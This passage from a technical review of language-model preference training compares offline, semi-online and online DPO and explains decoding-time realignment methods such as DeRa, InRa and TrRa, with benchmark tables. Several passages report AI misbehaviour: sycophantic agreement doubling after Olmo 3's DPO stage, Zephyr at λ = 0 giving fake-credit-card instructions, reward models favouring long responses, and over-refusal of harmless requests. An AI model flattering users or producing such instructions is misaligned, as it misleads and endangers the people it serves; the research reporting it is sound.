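| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO and took 42% less time than iterative DPO. The other half may come from fresh responses, or from the way iterative DPO generates eight responses and trains on the best and worst. When almost half the labels were wrong, iterative DPO did far worse than offline DPO and got worse with every round. Fresh responses do harm when the judge has learned the wrong preferences, which fits the OAIF paper's finding that the choice of annotator mattered a lot.

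Some of the evidence from Tang and colleagues fits this explanation poorly. They too found that separate preference models judged more accurately than policies of the same size. But a separate model had already labeled their shuffled data, and offline training on it still did worse than online training. DP3O passes on probabilities rather than only which response won, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that a separate judge isn't sufficient by itself.

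Tang and colleagues also found that a policy that classifies response pairs more accurately doesn't necessarily generate better responses. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed at about half or slightly below, yet the online policies generated better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to response quality.

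The DPO and IPO losses depend on the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so a policy can rank a pair correctly while moving probability from the winner to responses outside the pair, as in the earlier three-response example. Tang and colleagues saw the probability of winning responses fall in all their experiments, most sharply in offline training. Song and colleagues show that this can help if the pairs contain only mediocre responses and the model generalises towards better ones. Offline training can't check where the probability went because, unlike online training, it doesn't sample the model's new responses and have them judged.

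### How fresh do the responses have to be?

Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO outperformed offline DPO, but such comparisons change both the algorithm and the source of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses from a copy of itself and changed how often they updated the copy. Offline DPO never updated it, semi-online versions updated it every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, and online DPO updated it after every step.

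They also ran GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. A program checked the final answers for mathematics, and every method used the same reward model for general instructions. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.

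| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | not reported |
| Semi-online, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online, every 5 steps | not tested | not tested | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

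These gaps seem to come from the policy moving away from its data during training. The offline responses came from the starting model, so an initial mismatch between the dataset and the model can't explain the gaps. A better judge can't explain them either, because the same program checked the mathematics throughout. Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO within the margin of error, which suggests that sampling matters more here than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning.

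The responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, updating the copy that generated them every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, which is consistent with the earlier DeepMind study, where a light shuffle did no harm. On general instructions, an interval of 100 steps made training unstable, but that experiment used only 1,000 prompts and went through them all every 32 steps. Longer intervals are useful because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest model.

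Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model. Their online and semi-online runs on general instructions also produced increasingly long responses, because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher. They tried to limit this by choosing checkpoints with a length-adjusted score, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length, but some of the large AlpacaEval gap could still reflect the reward model's biases. The smaller gap in mathematics is stronger evidence that online training does better.

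### When offline training is enough

Online training costs much more when each response involves many actions in the outside world. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. When they tried online reinforcement learning, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded searches, then ran offline DPO on 21,000 pairs. The fine-tuned model generated both responses in each pair and a stronger model scored them, so the data matched the policy at the start of DPO.

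DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese, OffSeeker scored 26.6, compared with 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained partly online. WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of the same size as OffSeeker, scored 31.8, although OffSeeker beat it on three of the other five benchmarks. Online training produced a much larger gain for WebSailor-v2-30B, which rose from 28.3 after fine-tuning to 44.1, but DeepDive-9B fell slightly, from 15.7 to 15.1. These systems differ in size and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of online training. The results do show that offline training can produce a competitive, though not the best, small agent at a fraction of the cost.

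Developers of general-purpose models also still use offline DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes it as a stage between supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning. Many of the preferred responses come from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. This follows the idea, called delta learning, that the contrast between two responses matters more than the quality of either. Responses that no longer helped as fine-tuning examples could still provide a useful training signal when paired with worse ones. This is a reason to use offline DPO before online training rather than in place of it.

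A large contrast doesn't guarantee good results. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of preference data in which one model wrote all the preferred responses and another wrote all the rejected ones. Across five pairs of models, this data improved Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by an average of 0.55 points on seven benchmarks, compared with 3.18 points for the preference mix that the Olmo developers had built for an earlier model.

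Training on the pairs can also have unintended effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to go along with what the user says, through the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the online reinforcement learning that followed did not undo the increase. Training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on the Qwen pairs, so the source of the pairs accounts for at least part of the problem.

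## Can the strength of alignment be changed after training?

Whether training is online or offline, developers have to choose β, the weight on the KL penalty, before it starts. They don't know in advance which value will align the policy enough without letting it over-optimise, so they usually train a separate model for each of several values and compare them. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* shows how to estimate what the other training runs would have produced, using only one aligned model and its reference model.

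### The theorem

The method follows from the closed form for the best policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then normalises. Replacing β with β/λ turns that factor into exp(λr/β), which is the old factor raised to the power λ. Computing it doesn't require the reward because, as in the derivation of DPO, exp(r/β) is proportional to the aligned model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Substituting this ratio gives the best policy at strength β/λ:

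π_(β/λ)(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^λ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all responses. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and 1 gives the aligned model. Values in between blend the two, while values above 1 extrapolate to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

In the earlier two-response example, training with β at 0.1 multiplied the better response's odds by 16, raising its probability from 20% to 80%. Setting λ to 0.5 instead multiplies the original odds by the square root of 16, or 4, which raises the probability to 50%, just as training with β at 0.2 did. Setting λ to 2 multiplies them by 16², or 256, which raises the probability to 98.5%, the optimum for a β of 0.05.

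### From whole responses to single tokens

The theorem is about whole responses, and a language model has too many of them to compute the sum. DeRa therefore applies the same formula to one token at a time. At each step, both models read the prompt and the response so far, and each computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. DeRa mixes the two sets of logits and samples the next token from

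softmax( λ · h_aligned + (1 − λ) · h_ref )

where h stands for the logits and softmax turns them into probabilities. If a token's logit is 1 in the reference model and 3 in the aligned model, then λ = 2 gives it 5.

For responses longer than one token, this rule is only an approximation, except at λ = 0 and λ = 1. Suppose the reference model starts a response with A or B equally often, and follows A with a1 or a2 equally often. Let exp(r/β) be 4 for the response A-a1 and 1 for every other response. At λ = 2, the exact model starts with A 89.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% under the per-token rule.

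The rule is inexact for the first token because it doesn't account for how λ changes the value of later tokens. In the aligned model, the weight on starting with A is the average of exp(r/β) over the possible second tokens, (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, compared with 1 for B. At λ = 2, the weight on A should be the average of the squares, (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, but the rule squares the average and gives 6.25. The rule is exact for the second token, since nothing follows it.

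Above λ = 1, the rule always gives too little weight to openings whose continuations vary in quality. Between 0 and 1 it gives them too much, though the error in this example is small. At λ = 0.5, the rule starts with A 61.3% of the time instead of 60%. At high λ, the error can change which opening is more likely. If exp(r/β) is instead 3 for every response starting with B, then B is a safe choice, while A leads to the best response only if the right token follows. At λ = 10, the exact model then starts with A about 90% of the time, while the per-token rule does so about 14% of the time.

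*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Tianlin Liu co-wrote, helps to explain the error in general terms. It examines how models that predict one token at a time can plan ahead, and proves that such a model can represent the optimal policy exactly if each token's logit is the sum of its immediate reward and a "soft value", which summarises the rewards of everything that could follow. In DeRa, therefore, multiplying by λ correctly rescales the immediate reward but not the soft value, which would have to be recomputed at the new strength.

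Recomputing the soft values exactly for a new β takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the response. A model retrained at the new β can learn to approximate them, but DeRa, which involves no retraining, cannot. Blondel and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence between a next-token model and the optimum is at most twice the maximum response length times the largest error in any logit. Small errors could therefore add up over a long response, but this is an upper limit and gives little information about the typical case.

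### How closely DeRa matches retraining

Tianlin Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training models at several values of β and comparing them with DeRa. Their first test used a reward they could compute exactly. They trained T5-small, a small Google model, to summarise news articles, and penalised summaries outside 40 to 50 tokens. As λ rose, DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. DeRa also reproduced the retrained models' over-optimisation. The quality of the summaries fell in both cases, because a model can satisfy a length rule without summarising anything.

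In the next test, on TL;DR, the researchers trained a larger model, T5-Large, with an online policy gradient method against a reward model, with β at 0.1. They then varied λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to lowering β from 0.2 to 0.01, and had PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates stayed close to those of the retrained models, even at high λ. With DeRa, a β below 0.1 worked better, and retraining confirmed this.

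DeRa and the retrained models had similar pairwise accuracy at low λ, but the gap widened as λ increased. Pairwise accuracy is the share of human-labelled pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. Win rates depend only on the quality of the sampled summaries, so two models can have similar win rates while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text. The agreement on win rates matters more for choosing β.

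The most useful result came from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that its developers had trained using DPO with β at 0.1. The researchers varied λ from 0 to 2 and scored the responses on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. The score was about at its peak at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at λ = 0.5. Since preference training often damages mathematical ability, they guessed that doubling β would protect it with little loss on MT-Bench, and they retrained the model to check. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 30.02 against the original's 12.74. The SFT model had scored 36.47, so the larger β prevented most of the loss. DeRa had shown only that there was room to increase β, and the evidence that this helped with mathematics came from retraining.

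Very high values of λ produced poor text. When PaLM 2 rewrote lists of arguments as prose, it invented arguments at a low λ and was faithful to the list at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the list word for word and added stray characters. Zephyr's text also became garbled at λ = 10. The per-token approximation may be part of the cause, but a model trained with a very small β could fail in similar ways, and these examples don't separate the two causes.

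Running two models for every token doubles both the decoding time and the memory. Averaging the two models' weights into a single model avoids this, but gave worse results on Zephyr. Developers can also use DeRa to find a promising β, retrain once at that value and then run the new model normally, as the researchers did with Zephyr.

Keeping λ adjustable would let a developer choose a different alignment strength for each user or task. Such a setting can weaken or strengthen safety behaviour. Zephyr at λ = 0 gave instructions for making a fake credit card. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) mixed in a safer model's predictions, which made models refuse more of the harmful requests and also some harmless ones.

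### Relatives and successors

Proxy-tuning, published a month before DeRa, also mixes logits from differently trained models. It adds the change that fine-tuning makes to a small model's logits to the logits of a larger model. Multi-objective decoding combines several models trained on different rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and gives each its own weight.

In March 2025, Zhu, Zhang and Wang tried to avoid needing a second model by putting both versions into a single network (*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*). They copied the model's first layer, changed the copy so that it initially passed its input through unaltered, and placed it before the original layers. They then trained only the new layer with DPO, keeping the rest of the network frozen. When the model generates text, one path goes through the new layer and the other skips it, and λ sets how the logits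 from the two paths are mixed.

In the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of λ varies by ability. Arena-Hard measures win rates on difficult user requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| λ | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 56.37 | 82.22 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 57.26 | 77.75 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 58.44 | 72.71 | 6.70 |
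| 1.5 | 50.8% | 59.59 | 68.99 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 61.05 | 65.50 | 5.58 |

No single λ is best for everything, which is a reason to keep it adjustable. How scores change with λ also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score, for example, rose from 57.01 at λ = 0 to 60.65 at λ = 1, then fell to 54.74 at λ = 2.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, June 2025) presented the same design under the name InRa and compared it with DeRa, which mixed the SFT model with one fully trained by DPO. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard.

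| Model | SFT | Full DPO | DeRa, λ = 2 | InRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8% | 15.6% | 9.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0% | 11.6% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% | 34.3% |

DeRa did better than InRa on the two larger models and worse on the two smaller ones. On the smallest, extrapolating with DeRa was worse than using the DPO model unchanged. On the second turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, InRa scored only 5.58 at λ = 2, while DeRa scored 8.28. Zhu and colleagues attribute InRa's low score to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. But full DPO on the same data scored 7.80, above the SFT model's 7.01, so the added layer probably contributed to InRa's low score.

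InRa needs only one set of weights, and training its new layer on Qwen2.5-7B took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for full DPO. But it saves less than one might expect from a single network, because both paths still run through all the original layers and the memory needed to store earlier tokens' intermediate results doubles.

The same paper's other method, TrRa, avoids the extra computation during decoding by training one ordinary model to imitate DeRa's mixed predictions. The reference was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the aligned model was DeepScaleR, a version that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning for 3,800 GPU hours. After 200 training steps with λ at 1.5, the new model used 37% fewer tokens than the reference on three mathematics tests and matched or slightly exceeded DeepScaleR's accuracy on all three. At λ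 = 10 it used 51% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell back to roughly that of the reference. TrRa takes much less computation than repeating the reinforcement learning, but each new value of λ requires another short training run.

Zhu and colleagues also tried negative values of λ, which push a model away from what the extra training taught it. They trained InRa's added layer on short solutions to mathematics problems and then set λ below zero on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model reasoned for longer, and its accuracy rose by nearly 4% on average over the same three tests.

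*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extended DeRa to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, the reference and aligned models each predict a distribution over slightly cleaner images, and λ sets the balance between the two. As with tokens, mixing the models step by step only approximates mixing their distributions over finished images. Diffusion Blend (2025) had already applied decoding-time realignment to image models, using a different mathematical description of the diffusion process.

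In their main test, the researchers trained SDXL, an open image model, at six values of β from 500 to 10,000. They then used each trained model to approximate the others and compared the results on three automatic scores. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error was below 0.5% of the average score.

That figure looks better than it is, because the retrained models differed so little from each other. Approximations made from the model trained at β = 2,000 were off by at most about 0.0003 for the three larger values of β on PickScore, a measure of how much people would like an image. Assuming no change in the score would have given an error of at most 0.0005. Approximating β = 500 from the same model, which requires λ = 4, produced an error of 0.003.

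A harder test went in the other direction, starting from a model that was trained at β = 500 and had visibly over-optimised. Setting λ to 0.25 brought back much of the detail and style of the model trained at β = 2,000. Each SDXL training run took about 336 GPU hours, so replacing a search over five values of β with a single run would save about 1,340 GPU hours.

### What changing λ can and can't repair

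DeRa can be used with either online or offline training, so it does not support one over the other. Tianlin Liu and colleagues tested it on TL;DR with both kinds of model, and in both cases its win rates followed those of retrained models. Both models had been trained with β at 0.1, but the DeRa results suggested a smaller β for the online policy gradient model and a larger one for the offline DPO model. The same β can evidently produce different strengths of alignment in practice. One possible reason is that DPO's KL penalty becomes ineffective when all the labels for a pair favor the same response, a weakness Azar and colleagues identified.

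The theorem assumes that the aligned model is the optimum for the true reward, but offline training may not reach it. In that case, the formula still works, but for the reward implied by the ratio between the two models' probabilities instead of the true one. Changing λ then changes how strongly the policy follows this implied reward, including any mistakes in it.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The first is the best and the third is the worst, but the offline data only compare the first with the second. As in the earlier three-response example, DPO ranks the pair correctly but moves probability to the third response, so the probabilities become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Setting λ to 2 raises the third response to 0.73. Setting it to 0.6 lowers the third to 0.26 and raises the first to 0.54, the highest probability any λ can give it.

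This suggests, though it wasn't measured directly, that changing λ moves a model along its own trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If the model has gone too far, a lower λ can bring it back towards its best point, as with the over-optimised image model. If it has stopped too early, a higher λ can help, sometimes by a lot. DeRa raised the DPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 45.5% to 58.0% on Arena-Hard. But Tang and colleagues found that online policies generally did better than offline ones at equal KL divergence and reached higher peaks, so an offline model at its best λ could still fall short of an online one. The DeRa experiments on TL;DR could have tested this, but they didn't compare the online and offline models at equal KL divergence.
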